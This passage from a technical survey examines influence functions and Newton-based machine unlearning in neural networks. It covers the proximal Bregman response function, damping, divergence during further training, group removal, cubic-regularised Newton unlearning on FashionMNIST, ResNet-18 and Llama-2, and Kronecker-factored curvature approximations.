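θˢ + ε(G + λI)⁻¹g_F

This is the influence-function update with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. (The paper by Bae and colleagues omits the ½ in the second step and the factor of 2 in the derivative, so the two slips cancel.)

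An off-diagonal entry of G couples two parameters that affect the same outputs. G only approximates the training loss's Hessian, which has a further part that depends on how the outputs curve as the parameters move and can make some eigenvalues negative. But G is the exact Hessian of the first PBRF term at θˢ, because the divergence subtracts the slopes that multiply this further part. Using G therefore adds no error of its own when the target is the PBRF.

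In this derivation, damping is a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. At λ = 0.001, the value Bae and colleagues used for most networks, moving a distance of 1 adds 0.0005 to the objective, so the move lowers the objective only if it reduces the other terms by more than that. Along a direction where G has eigenvalue μ, the damped step is μ/(μ + λ) times the undamped one. At the same λ, that is 99.9% of the undamped step when μ is 1, half when μ is 0.001 and about 1% when μ is 0.00001.

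Changing the damping therefore changes the quantity being estimated, as well as the numerical stability of the calculation. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence* that as the damping λ grows without limit, the ranking of training examples becomes the same as one based on plain gradient similarity. Weight decay differs because it penalises distance from zero during training and so changes where training ends.

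### How closely the estimates match

Bae and colleagues compared the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with the results of three procedures. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the MNIST networks.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
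| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removed examples, correlations within about ±0.45 could easily arise by chance, so the results for retraining from scratch are consistent with no relationship. The estimates match the PBRF far better, although their ranking for LeNet is only moderately accurate.

Much of this agreement follows from how Bae and colleagues define the PBRF. Linearizing it gives the influence formula, so the two should agree for a single example among thousands unless the network is very nonlinear or the solver is poor.

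In a more independent test, Bae and colleagues continued ordinary training twice, with and without the example, and took the difference, as in the second row of the three-point table. On four data sets, the Pearson correlation between this difference and the influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for warm-start retraining alone. Much of the apparent fragility in those networks therefore came from the extra training, not the estimates. A similar effect could explain the ImageNet results of Basu and colleagues, where test losses changed even when nothing was removed.

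### What the PBRF implies for unlearning

Whether this makes influence functions useful depends on the task. Finding mislabelled examples, for instance, does not require knowing what retraining would produce. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images, then ranked the images by the PBRF's estimate of each one's effect on its own loss. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and ranking by influence functions worked about as well.

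Unlearning has a fixed target, the retrained model, so the gaps count against an estimate as much as the errors do. However, some of the non-convergence gap might disappear in practice, though the warm-start gap would remain. Bae and colleagues retrained for 50% longer than the original training, while a company that retrains would normally follow the original schedule.

If a network trained with squared error and no weight decay fits every example exactly, the PBRF can be far from the retrained model. Every example then has a gradient of zero, including the one to be forgotten, so the influence step is zero. The PBRF also leaves the parameters unchanged, because they already minimise its objective. The influence estimate therefore matches the PBRF exactly, even though the model may still have memorised an example that the retrained model never saw.

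The PBRF also penalises any change to the outputs on the retained data, even if those outputs depend on something the model learned only from the forget set. This helps preserve accuracy, but it can also preserve the influence that unlearning should remove. A removal certificate is a claim about the retrained model, so an influence estimate's small distance to the PBRF can't support one.

The two targets agree in the convex cases from earlier sections. For a linear model at a minimum of its loss, the slopes that the Bregman divergence subtracts add up to zero, so without damping or weight decay, the PBRF is the retrained model.

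### Why predictions fade during further training

The poor predictions may also be due to the path that training takes. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) argue that non-convexity is not the main problem. They prove that if the Hessian at the trained parameters has no zero eigenvalues, then after a small change in an example's weight there is exactly one nearby point with the same gradient as before. The influence formula gives the direction and initial speed of the movement towards that point. If the trained parameters are a local minimum, so is the nearby point.

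This result applies to unconverged parameters too. In the early-stopping example, the total loss has gradient (−1, −0.5) at (1.5, −1). The point where the loss on b and c has the same gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), which is the PBRF. But as Schioppa and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that retraining would end there.

To predict where training goes, we can follow the effect of the removal through every step. Let r be the rate at which the parameters change as the forgotten example loses weight. With gradient descent at learning rate η, each training step updates r to

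(I − ηH_D)r + ηg_F

where H_D and g_F are the Hessian and gradient at the current parameters. The second part is the direct effect of the example on this step. The first part carries forward the effects of earlier steps. Along a direction with curvature μ, it multiplies them by 1 − ημ, so they shrink if the curvature is positive (and the learning rate isn't too large) and grow if it is negative. If training settles at a minimum with an invertible Hessian, r stops changing when H_D·r = g_F, which gives the influence function's H_D⁻¹g_F.

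TracIn, an attribution method that adds up gradient products from several points in training, leaves out the Hessian term, −ηH_D·r. It adds up the direct effects of all the steps unchanged, so, as Schioppa and colleagues show, it ignores how a change at one step alters all the later ones.

They also prove a bound on how far apart two training runs can drift after a small change of size ε in an example's weight. If S is the sum of the learning rates so far, the distance is at most

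CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

where C limits how much the change in weight alters the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. An upper bound alone doesn't show that runs diverge, so Schioppa and colleagues tested it. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, keeping all randomness the same between runs. After they gave 16 training examples extra weight, the distance between the runs grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

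The predictions got worse as training continued. In each of nine repetitions, Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and measured the effect on 16 test examples. After a few steps, the influence scores for BERT correlated strongly with the actual changes in loss, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, the correlation was weaker from the start and declined steadily.

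Random seeds can't explain this decline, because the compared runs used the same batches in the same order. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited amount of further training, and that comparing them with full retraining is a mistake. This fits the account by Bae and colleagues, who note that damping has much the same effect as early stopping, at least for quadratic losses.

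Schioppa and colleagues also found a use for short-range predictions. For each test example the model got wrong, they retrieved the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected many more errors than doing the same with random examples that had the same wrong label. With ResNet, the success rate was only 2% higher than with random examples, on average. The method edits a model's behaviour, which is easier than reproducing the result of training without certain data.

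### Differentiating through training

Unrolled differentiation applies the update for r along the path that training took, using the gradients and Hessians of its batches. It doesn't require convergence or an inverse Hessian. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite several versions published since 2019. They report that the method usually predicts better than influence functions but takes more computation. They reduce its memory use by updating r alongside the parameters, so they don't need to store every Hessian.

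Following r suits unlearning less well than attribution, because each new deletion request requires replaying the original training and computing a Hessian-vector product at every step. This takes more computation than retraining without the forgotten examples. Also, r is only the initial rate of change, so predicting the effect of full removal still requires extrapolation.

### What the distributional account proves

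Unrolled differentiation also links the training path to the distributional view of influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, in training runs that reach a local minimum, the response r approaches the influence function as training continues, even if the loss is not convex. They expect r to diverge at a saddle point, because a tiny change in the loss could send the parameters in either direction.

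Their other assumptions are demanding:

- The learning rate has to shrink at a suitable pace, and training has to approach its minimum fast enough.
- Both the parameters and r have to remain bounded throughout training.
- The removed example's gradient must have no component along flat directions at the minimum.
- Eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimum can be zero, but nonzero ones can't be arbitrarily small.

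The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the near-zero eigenvalues that Bui and colleagues describe. The theorem also leaves part of r undetermined. In the limit, r is the influence function computed with a pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian only along directions with nonzero curvature, plus a component along flat directions that can depend on the whole training path. This component vanishes for logistic regression and similar models, and it barely affected the measured outputs of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete.

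This theorem is compatible with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues found, because the two results concern different situations. Schioppa and colleagues calculated influence at one point and used it to predict training after that point, during which the runs moved apart. Mlodozeniec and colleagues calculate it at the end of training and assume that r stays bounded, which rules out the unlimited growth that the exponential divergence suggests. On the concrete data, the correlation between influence predictions and unrolled differentiation reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates.

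A second theorem doesn't model the training path. It assumes that the trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with a lower loss are more likely. When an example's weight changes slightly, shifting every model by its own influence step best approximates the new distribution, in the limit where all the probability lies on the lowest-loss parameters. This theorem doesn't require convexity either, but the removed example must have the same loss at every global minimum.

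The distributional target suits unlearning because certified removal also compares distributions of models. If a company shifts its model by the influence step, the result only has to look like a typical draw from the retrained distribution, not match a particular retrained model. But both theorems concern small changes in the weight of training examples. Removing a large group could send some training runs to different minima, and shifting each model slightly within its current region wouldn't reproduce that.

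### Removing groups from networks

Koh and colleagues found that influence estimates for groups in convex models ranked the effects well but were usually too small. They left open whether this also holds in neural networks. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied group removal using the PBRF as the reference. They optimised the full nonlinear PBRF objective for each group, so their comparison includes the linearization error, which was very small for single examples.

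They tested logistic regression on photographs of dogs and fish, a fully connected network on MNIST, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. For each model, they removed 100 random groups and predicted the change in loss on 100 test examples. The ordinary influence estimate already ranked the groups accurately, but it predicted the size of the loss changes less reliably.

Because the group estimate is a sum, a value near zero can mean either that every member has a weak effect or that strong effects cancel. Choi and colleagues measure this variation as half the variance of the members' scores for a given test example. In all three models, groups with more variation tended to have larger errors. This is only a correlation, since they have no theorem that bounds the error by the variation.

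Choi and colleagues' correction subtracts the removed examples' curvature from the quadratic objective. That leaves the damped Gauss–Newton matrix of the retained set, so minimising the corrected objective over all parameters would give a Newton-step update with that matrix. To avoid inverting it, they consider only a few directions. The simplest version changes the length of the ordinary influence step. A second version splits the group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and adjusts the length of each cluster's step.

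The table shows how well the corrected estimates predicted the PBRF's changes in loss. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, including the size of the effects.

| Model | Share of training data removed | R², one length | R², two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

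Adjusting a single step length improved on the ordinary estimate in all three models, as the leverage analysis of convex models would suggest. Using two clusters helped further because the correct step can also differ in direction. In the MNIST network, the two clusters' effects on the ten digit classes were usually almost unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03.

These results suggest that the good rankings from convex models carry over to networks, provided that the PBRF is the reference and the groups are random. They provide little evidence about retraining, which group estimates predicted poorly in the preliminary tests of Basu and colleagues. The correction reduces the linearization error but can't eliminate the warm-start gap, which also grows as more examples are removed.

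## Newton unlearning in networks with degenerate Hessians

Choi and colleagues' group correction avoided inverting a network's curvature matrix by adjusting the step along only one or two directions. A full Newton step uses every direction, and a trained network's loss is nearly flat along most of them. Bui and colleagues show that the usual ways of inverting the curvature matrix of such a network can destroy its performance, and propose a version of Newton unlearning that automatically limits the size of its steps.

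### The eigenvalues of a trained network

The Hessian of a trained network usually has a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), an image classifier with 28 million parameters and 50,000 training images had a large concentration of eigenvalues at zero and roughly as many large ones as there were classes. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021), a network with only 7,861 parameters had about ten eigenvalues that stood out from the rest, the largest of which was 95.6. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) argues that the tiny eigenvalues together account for a non-trivial share of the Hessian's total magnitude.

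Some of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports negative eigenvalues even after hundreds of passes through the data at a carefully chosen learning rate, so short or poorly tuned training is an unlikely explanation.

Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 images of clothing in ten classes. The number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues fell rapidly as training converged. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, the Hessian eigenvalues clustered around zero and some were negative, although memory limits restricted this estimate to ten random batches of eight examples.

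Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace most near-zero eigenvalues to symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the network's outputs the same. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, doubling the first and halving the second doesn't change the output. The loss is therefore flat as the weights are rescaled in this way, and the Hessian at a minimum has a zero eigenvalue. A two-layer linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs has N² flat directions and only NC directions with curvature. Most practical networks also apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The nonlinearity breaks most of the symmetries, but only weakly, so many zero eigenvalues become small but nonzero.

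To test this on real data, Kühn and Rosenow trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a copy that had no ReLU. The linear copy had 900 directions with substantial curvature. The top 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors of the ReLU network, ranked by eigenvalue, covered 95% of those 900 directions, so the linear copy was flat in nearly all the remaining directions. They rescaled the images to get such a clean separation. With the original images, the transition was more gradual.

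The linear copy has two groups of flat directions, which matter differently for unlearning. Moving the parameters along 383,232 of them changes no output for any input, so no example's loss has a slope along these directions, and they can't carry information about a forgotten example into the predictions. Moving along the other 26,748 changes the outputs only for inputs with features that barely vary in the training data, so a network could use these directions to fit an unusual image without disturbing its predictions for the rest.

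### Why small eigenvalues produce long steps

Let the unit vectors uᵢ be the eigenvectors of the retained Hessian H_R, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let cᵢ be the slope of the retained loss along uᵢ. The Newton step is

−H_R⁻¹g_R = −Σ (cᵢ/λᵢ)uᵢ

The Newton step divides the slope cᵢ along each Hessian eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue λᵢ, so a zero eigenvalue makes the step undefined. The pseudo-inverse, a common remedy, skips the directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. The squared length of the step is then the sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ² over the other directions. Damping instead adds a constant γ to every eigenvalue, which gives a squared length of Σ cᵢ²/(λᵢ + γ)².

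The table shows how far each method moves along a direction with a slope of 0.01. Positive numbers are downhill.

| Eigenvalue | Pseudo-inverse | Damping of 0.001 | Damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.05 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| −0.0009 | −11 | 100 | 0.1 |

The pseudo-inverse step grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero, but is zero when the eigenvalue is exactly zero. The result can therefore depend on which tiny eigenvalues the software rounds to zero. Damping of 0.001 multiplies a slope by at most 1,000 if the eigenvalue isn't negative, but a slightly negative eigenvalue can almost cancel the damping and make the step very large. Bui and colleagues note that the damping has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. They used 0.001 in their experiments but didn't report whether it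 met this condition.

A long step would be harmless if the loss were exactly quadratic. A network's loss is close to quadratic only near the trained parameters, and a step of length 1,000 ends far outside that region.

Bui and colleagues also incorrectly describe damping as the solution to a least-squares problem with a penalty on the step. Solving that problem would multiply each slope by λᵢ/(λᵢ² + γ), which never exceeds about 16 when γ is 0.001, so it would have produced much shorter steps than their formula.

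### Damping set by the length of the step

Their alternative, called CuReNU, adapts cubic regularisation, an optimisation method that Nesterov and Polyak published in 2006. It adds a cubic penalty to the local quadratic approximation:

L_R(θ*) + g_Rᵀδ + ½δᵀH_Rδ + (M/6)‖δ‖³

The constant M limits how fast the Hessian can change, so that moving the parameters by a distance of 1 changes it by at most M. If M is large enough, this expression never falls below the true retained loss, and minimising it can't make the retained loss worse. Setting its slope to zero gives

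δ = −(H_R + (M/2)‖δ‖I)⁻¹g_R

This is a damped Newton step with damping equal to M/2 times the step's length. Like fixed damping, it penalises distance from the trained parameters, but the penalty rises faster with distance.

The length of δ appears on both sides of the equation, so a program has to search for it. More damping always shortens the step, so the program can start from a value that makes every eigenvalue of the damped Hessian positive and increase the damping until the two sides are equal. Along a flat direction with slope c, the step has length √(2c/M). For a slope of 0.01 and M = 5, that is 0.063, compared with 10 under fixed damping of 0.001.

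Repeating this step guarantees that CuReNU approaches a point where the retained gradient is small and no Hessian eigenvalue is strongly negative. Ordinary Newton steps have no such guarantee and may diverge. However, the guarantee barely applies to the experiments. It requires a smoothly changing Hessian, which ReLU networks don't have, and CuReNU took only one step per request in the FashionMNIST tests. It also concerns the retained loss, which can be low even when the model is far from the retrained one.

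Nobody can compute the exact M for a large network, so Bui and colleagues chose it by trial: 5 for FashionMNIST, 50 for CIFAR-10, 80 for a news data set and 400 for TOFU. They present the method as a way to avoid tuning the damping, but it still requires a choice of M. In one FashionMNIST test, the results changed little over a range of M values.

### The stochastic version

CuReNU needs the whole Hessian, which has about 430 million entries even for a network with 20,728 parameters. The stochastic version, CuReNUS, uses Hessian-vector products instead. In each round, it computes the gradient on one random batch of retained examples and the Hessian-vector products on another. It then takes a few steps of gradient descent on the cubic approximation, starting from δ = 0, and adds the final δ to the parameters. A small random vector added to the gradient helps the search find directions of negative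 curvature that the gradient alone would miss. Most experiments used 10 or 20 rounds, with five steps per round.

The paper's equation for the inner step leaves out the cubic term. With learning rate η, it reads

δ ← δ − η(g + Hδ)

which is gradient descent on the ordinary quadratic approximation. The pseudocode does include the term, as M‖δ‖δ, although differentiating the penalty gives half of that. The same expression appears in an earlier version of the paper, *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which defines the constant differently and so makes it correct. The omission is therefore probably a misprint.

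The cubic term may make little difference with so few inner steps. Five steps at a learning rate of 0.01 multiply the slope along a flat direction by about 0.05. If the gradient has a length of 1, δ is at most about 0.05 long, and with M = 5 the cubic term has a length of about 0.0125. The small number of steps then limits the movement far more than the penalty does. For large gradients, the pseudocode instead takes a single step straight downhill, with a length set using M.

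### Results on a small image classifier

Bui and colleagues tested both versions on the FashionMNIST network, which has 20,728 parameters. They removed either a random 80% of the training images or a whole class. They compared both versions with ordinary gradient descent on the retained set and with two methods that don't use the Hessian, SCRUB and DELETE. SCRUB trains the network to depart from its original outputs on the forget set while keeping them on the retained set. DELETE trains it to give the forgotten examples new labels that come from the original model's predictions. The table gives average accuracy over three runs and the time for one request.

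| Method | Random 80%: forget set | Random 80%: retained set | Class: forget set | Class: retained set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 85.4% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 91.2% | 61 s |
| No update | 88.9% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 89.9% | – |
| Gradient descent | 89.4% | 89.5% | 84.7% | 90.1% | 9 s |
| Newton, pseudo-inverse | 9.7% | 9.8% | 1.4% | 8.9% | 6,186 s |
| Newton, damping of 0.001 | 8.5% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 6,229 s |
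| CuReNU | 86.1% | 86.4% | 1.4% | 88.7% | 6,355 s |
| CuReNUS | 85.9% | 86.3% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 36 s |
| SCRUB | 84.0% | 84.6% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 23 s |
| DELETE | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 0.9 s |

The two ordinary Newton methods reduced the network to chance accuracy, which is 10%. They would look successful if judged only by the forgotten class. The cubic methods came close to retraining in both tests. Random removal is a weak test, though, because the unchanged model is already within about 3.5 percentage points of the retrained one on both sets.

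The update lengths fit the eigenvalue explanation. For class removal, Bui and colleagues report an average length of 3,709 for the pseudo-inverse and 839 for damping, compared with 0.36 for CuReNU and 0.38 for CuReNUS. For the pseudo-inverse and damping, the standard deviations across runs were almost as large as the averages. The 2024 version of the paper prints the same numbers in its discussion of random removal, so it is unclear which test they come from.

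CuReNU isn't practical even for this small network, because it takes about 100 times as long as retraining. CuReNUS takes a little over half as long as retraining, and both SCRUB and DELETE are faster.

### ResNet-18 and Llama-2

On larger networks, Bui and colleagues could test only the stochastic version, CuReNUS. They removed a class in five rounds from a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. After the last round, CuReNUS had 2.3% accuracy on the forgotten class and 90.3% on the retained data, compared with 0.0% and 91.2% for retraining. SCRUB did slightly better than CuReNUS on both. Each round of CuReNUS took 42 seconds, and retraining took 125 seconds.

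The 2024 version left 17% accuracy on the forgotten class in a similar test. It used three inner steps instead of five and different batch sizes, so the method may need more tuning than Bui and colleagues suggest. CuReNUS also did less well on a ResNet-18 that had trained for longer and classified 99.9% of its training images correctly. It reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 1.8%, but accuracy on the retained data fell to 87.3%, compared with 98.0% for DELETE.

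Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on AG-News, a set of news items in four topics, and used CuReNUS to remove one topic. Accuracy was then 4.0% on that topic and 90.0% on the others, compared with 0.0% and 95.2% for retraining. CuReNUS took 85 seconds per round, and retraining took about 80 minutes.

TOFU is a harder test because the model has to forget particular answers. Bui and colleagues removed 10% of the questions in five rounds. They scored how closely the model's answers matched the reference answers from 0 to 1, and used a membership-inference attack to test whether forgotten examples could be distinguished from ones the model was never trained on. An attack score of 50 is equivalent to random guessing, and 100 means the two were always distinguished correctly.

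| Method | Match, forget set | Match, retained set | Attack score | Attack score, similar test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.39 | 0.57 | 87.8 | 63.7 |
| No update | 0.63 | 0.59 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Gradient descent | 0.51 | 0.81 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| SCRUB | 0.54 | 0.54 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| CuReNUS | 0.46 | 0.48 | 99.9 | 97.5 |

CuReNUS came closest to the retrained model on the forgotten answers, but did somewhat worse on the retained ones. The attack could still identify the forgotten examples almost perfectly. Bui and colleagues attribute the high scores to the test questions, which concern real authors and so are easy to distinguish from the fictitious ones. That explains why even the retrained model scores 87.8, but not the last column, which comes from a second experiment with test questions drawn from TOFU itself. There the retrained model's score fell to 63.7, while CuReNUS's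 stayed at 97.5. The unlearned model answers the forgotten questions less accurately, but the attack can still detect that it was trained on them, which a removal certificate is meant to rule out.

Bui and colleagues also fine-tuned all of Llama-2's parameters, with one random seed. In that test, leaving the model unchanged scored better than every unlearning method on their combined measure of closeness to retraining. CuReNUS had an attack score of 99.99.

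### Shorter steps or better use of curvature

The FashionMNIST results show that limiting the step prevents severe failure, but not how much the Hessian contributes once the step is short. With M = 5, a step of length 0.36 implies damping of 0.9, or 1.8 under the 2024 version's definition of the constant, or 3.6 under the conversion in the newer pseudocode. The cubic method therefore used between 900 and 3,600 times as much damping as the ordinary Newton method it beat. Bui and colleagues tested no other fixed damping value, so a constant damping of about 1 might have worked just as well. The results barely depended on M in their test, which makes this more plausible.

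With damping of 0.9, the Newton step multiplies the slope by about 1.1 in every direction whose eigenvalue is much smaller than 0.9, as plain gradient descent would. It treats only the steep directions differently, but this can still help. In the network with 7,861 parameters, the largest eigenvalue is 95.6, so a plain gradient step has to multiply every slope by less than about 0.02 to avoid increasing the slope in the steepest direction. The damped Newton step shortens the movement along the steep directions, so it can move about 50 times as far along the flat ones. It therefore mostly uses the couplings that make up a few steep directions.

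CuReNUS uses the curvature even less. Its five inner steps multiply the slope by nearly the same factor in a flat direction (0.05) as in one where the eigenvalue is 10 (0.041). A Newton step would divide the first slope by zero and the second by 10. CuReNUS still did about as well as the full method, or better.

Ordinary gradient descent left 84.7% accuracy on the forgotten class, which seems to support the case for using curvature. Bui and colleagues attribute the difference to their methods' stronger convergence guarantees. But gradient descent reached about the same retained accuracy as the cubic methods, so a failure to minimise the retained loss is unlikely to be the whole reason.

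An appendix suggests another explanation. Bui and colleagues write that adding a small negated gradient on the forget set helps keep the model from being "trapped at the original solution". This term directly raises the loss on the forgotten examples, but the pseudocode omits it, and Bui and colleagues don't specify which experiments used it. This matters for the ResNet-18 that had trained for longer, because CuReNUS reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 1.8%, while gradient descent on the retained data left it at 99.97%, as expected if the gradient on that data was already small. Separating the possible causes would require comparing the cubic step with a fixed-damping step and a plain gradient step of the same length, each with and without the extra term.

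### When the Newton step is zero

Degeneracy can also cause the opposite failure, in which the update does nothing. This happens with two of the three points from the earlier example, a = (1, 0) with target 3 and b = (1, 1) with target 0. The parameters (3, −3) fit both exactly. If we remove a, the retained loss depends only on b, which the model already fits, so the retained gradient is zero. Both rows of the retained Hessian are (1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The flat direction is (1, −1), which changes the prediction for a but not for b.

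| Procedure | Parameters | Retained loss | Prediction for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | (3, −3) | 0 | 3 |
| Newton step, pseudo-inverse or any damping | (3, −3) | 0 | 3 |
| Cubic step | (3, −3) | 0 | 3 |
| Retraining from (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining from (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

Every method that starts from the retained gradient leaves the model unchanged, and the model still predicts the forgotten target exactly. The retained loss and the gradient residual are zero, so neither can be used to detect the problem. The influence step is also zero, as in the exactly fitted network described earlier. Correcting for leverage doesn't help, because the leverage of a is 1 and the correction would divide zero by zero.

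The last two rows show that the result of retraining depends on where it starts, as it did when only c remained. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that a low retained loss is necessary for matching the retrained model, and that it is sufficient only if the loss has a single minimum.

Weight decay during training makes the solution unique again. With a penalty of 0.05‖θ‖², training on both points gives about (2.52, −2.29). The model no longer fits a exactly, so removing a leaves a retained gradient of (0.48, 0). The penalty also raises the eigenvalue along the flat direction from 0 to 0.1. The Newton step therefore lands exactly on (0, 0), where retraining would end from any starting point. This may partly explain why weight decay improved Basu and colleagues' estimates on Iris.

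The Newton step has to use a loss that includes the penalty. If we train with weight decay but leave it out of the update, the pseudo-inverse step ends at about (2.40, −2.40), and the model still predicts 2.4 for a. This mistake is easy to make because training software often applies weight decay separately from the loss. The 2024 version of the paper by Bui and colleagues lists a weight decay of 0.005 for the FashionMNIST network, but neither version says whether the Hessian in the experiments included it.

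Extra damping can also undo the benefit, since it shortens the step most along nearly flat directions. In the example with weight decay, a single cubic step with M = 5 would cover about a tenth of the distance, although the loss is exactly quadratic and no cubic penalty is needed. Methods that protect a network by keeping steps short rely on the retrained model being nearby, but it is far away when a forgotten example has moved the parameters a long way along a nearly flat direction.

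In a deep network, weight decay doesn't guarantee a unique minimum. It removes the flat directions that scale one layer up and the next one down, because these change the size of the parameters. In a linear network, it leaves the flat directions that rotate the hidden units, because rotation doesn't change that size. The rotations are harmless for unlearning, since they leave every output unchanged. The directions that need a penalty are those like (1, −1) in the example, where the loss on the retained data is the same whether or not the model has unlearned *a*.

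## Keeping or dropping the off-diagonal curvature terms

The cubic methods limited how far a Newton step could move a network's parameters, but the step also depends on which entries of the curvature matrix it uses. Large networks require an approximation to this matrix, and choosing one means making an assumption about which couplings between parameters matter.

Even replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix means assuming something about how parameters interact. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a network with ReLU units, the two matrices differ only in the couplings between layers. For example, in a network with output w₂·ReLU(w₁x), the output has no curvature along either weight alone, but when the unit is active, changing w₁ alters how sensitive the output is to w₂. The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out this effect.

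### Four ways to approximate the curvature

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Gauss–Newton matrix has a trillion entries. At four bytes each, they take up 4 terabytes.

For a model with a million parameters, the diagonal Fisher approximation keeps only a million of the trillion entries in the curvature matrix. The full Fisher information matrix averages the product of every pair of entries in the gradient, using labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions. For the usual classification losses, it equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. The diagonal of the Fisher matrix holds the average squared gradient for each weight and leaves out the interactions between weights. Some papers use the real labels instead, which gives the "empirical" Fisher matrix and can greatly understate the curvature of a well-trained model. In logistic regression,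 an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.99 contributes in proportion to 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, to the true matrix but only 0.01², or 0.0001, to the empirical one.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the couplings between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers. The slope of the loss along the weight from input j to output i is aⱼsᵢ, where aⱼ is the input and sᵢ is the slope of the loss along the output. The coupling between this weight and the one from input l to output k is therefore the average of aⱼaₗsᵢsₖ. K-FAC replaces this with the average of aⱼaₗ times the average of sᵢsₖ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it needs only two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one for the inputs and one for the slopes, and inverting both gives the inverse of the layer's approximate curvature matrix.

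K-FAC's approximation would be exact if inputs and slopes were independent. Suppose a weight's input and slope are each 2 for half the examples and 0 for the rest. The true curvature is 8 if both are 2 on the same examples and 0 if they are never 2 together, but K-FAC gives 4 in both cases.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, fixes this error. The eigenvectors of the two small matrices define new coordinates for the layer's weights, in which K-FAC's matrix is diagonal. EK-FAC keeps these coordinates but makes another pass through the data to measure the average squared slope along each one. It is therefore a diagonal method in better coordinates. Rewriting the three-point example with θ₁ + θ₂ similarly made a diagonal step exact. EK-FAC still misses any couplings that remain in the new coordinates.

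The last option is to approximate the inverse with an iterative solver that uses products with the Gauss–Newton matrix, much as Koh and Liang did with the Hessian. This keeps every coupling within and between layers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping a common solver after J iterations at learning rate α has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. After 1,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01, the extra damping is 0.1, so eigenvalues much smaller than that have little effect on the result. The paper's solver, ASTRA, uses the EK-FAC inverse to move faster along the flatter directions and usually converges in fewer than 200 iterations.

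| Approximation | Couplings kept | Numbers stored for the layer | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for the layer | All within the layer | 1 trillion | 4 TB |
| Diagonal Fisher | None | 1 million | 4 MB |
| K-FAC | Structured, within the layer | 2 million | 8 MB |
| EK-FAC | Structured, within the layer, with measured eigenvalues | 3 million | 12 MB |
| Gauss–Newton products | All, including between layers, subject to solver error | A few vectors of 1 million | 4 MB per vector |

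K-FAC needs more storage per weight when a layer isn't square. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, but its two K-FAC matrices have 17 million entries.

### Fisher forgetting adds noise without a Newton step

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, derived a Newton method for unlearning but had to give up the Newton step when they applied it to deep networks. For a quadratic loss, they prove a formula that turns a partly trained model into the one that retraining would have produced after the same length of time. For a converged model, the formula reduces to a Newton step. They then add noise to hide the remaining error, which gives

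θ* − H_R⁻¹g_R + c·H_R^(−1/4)n

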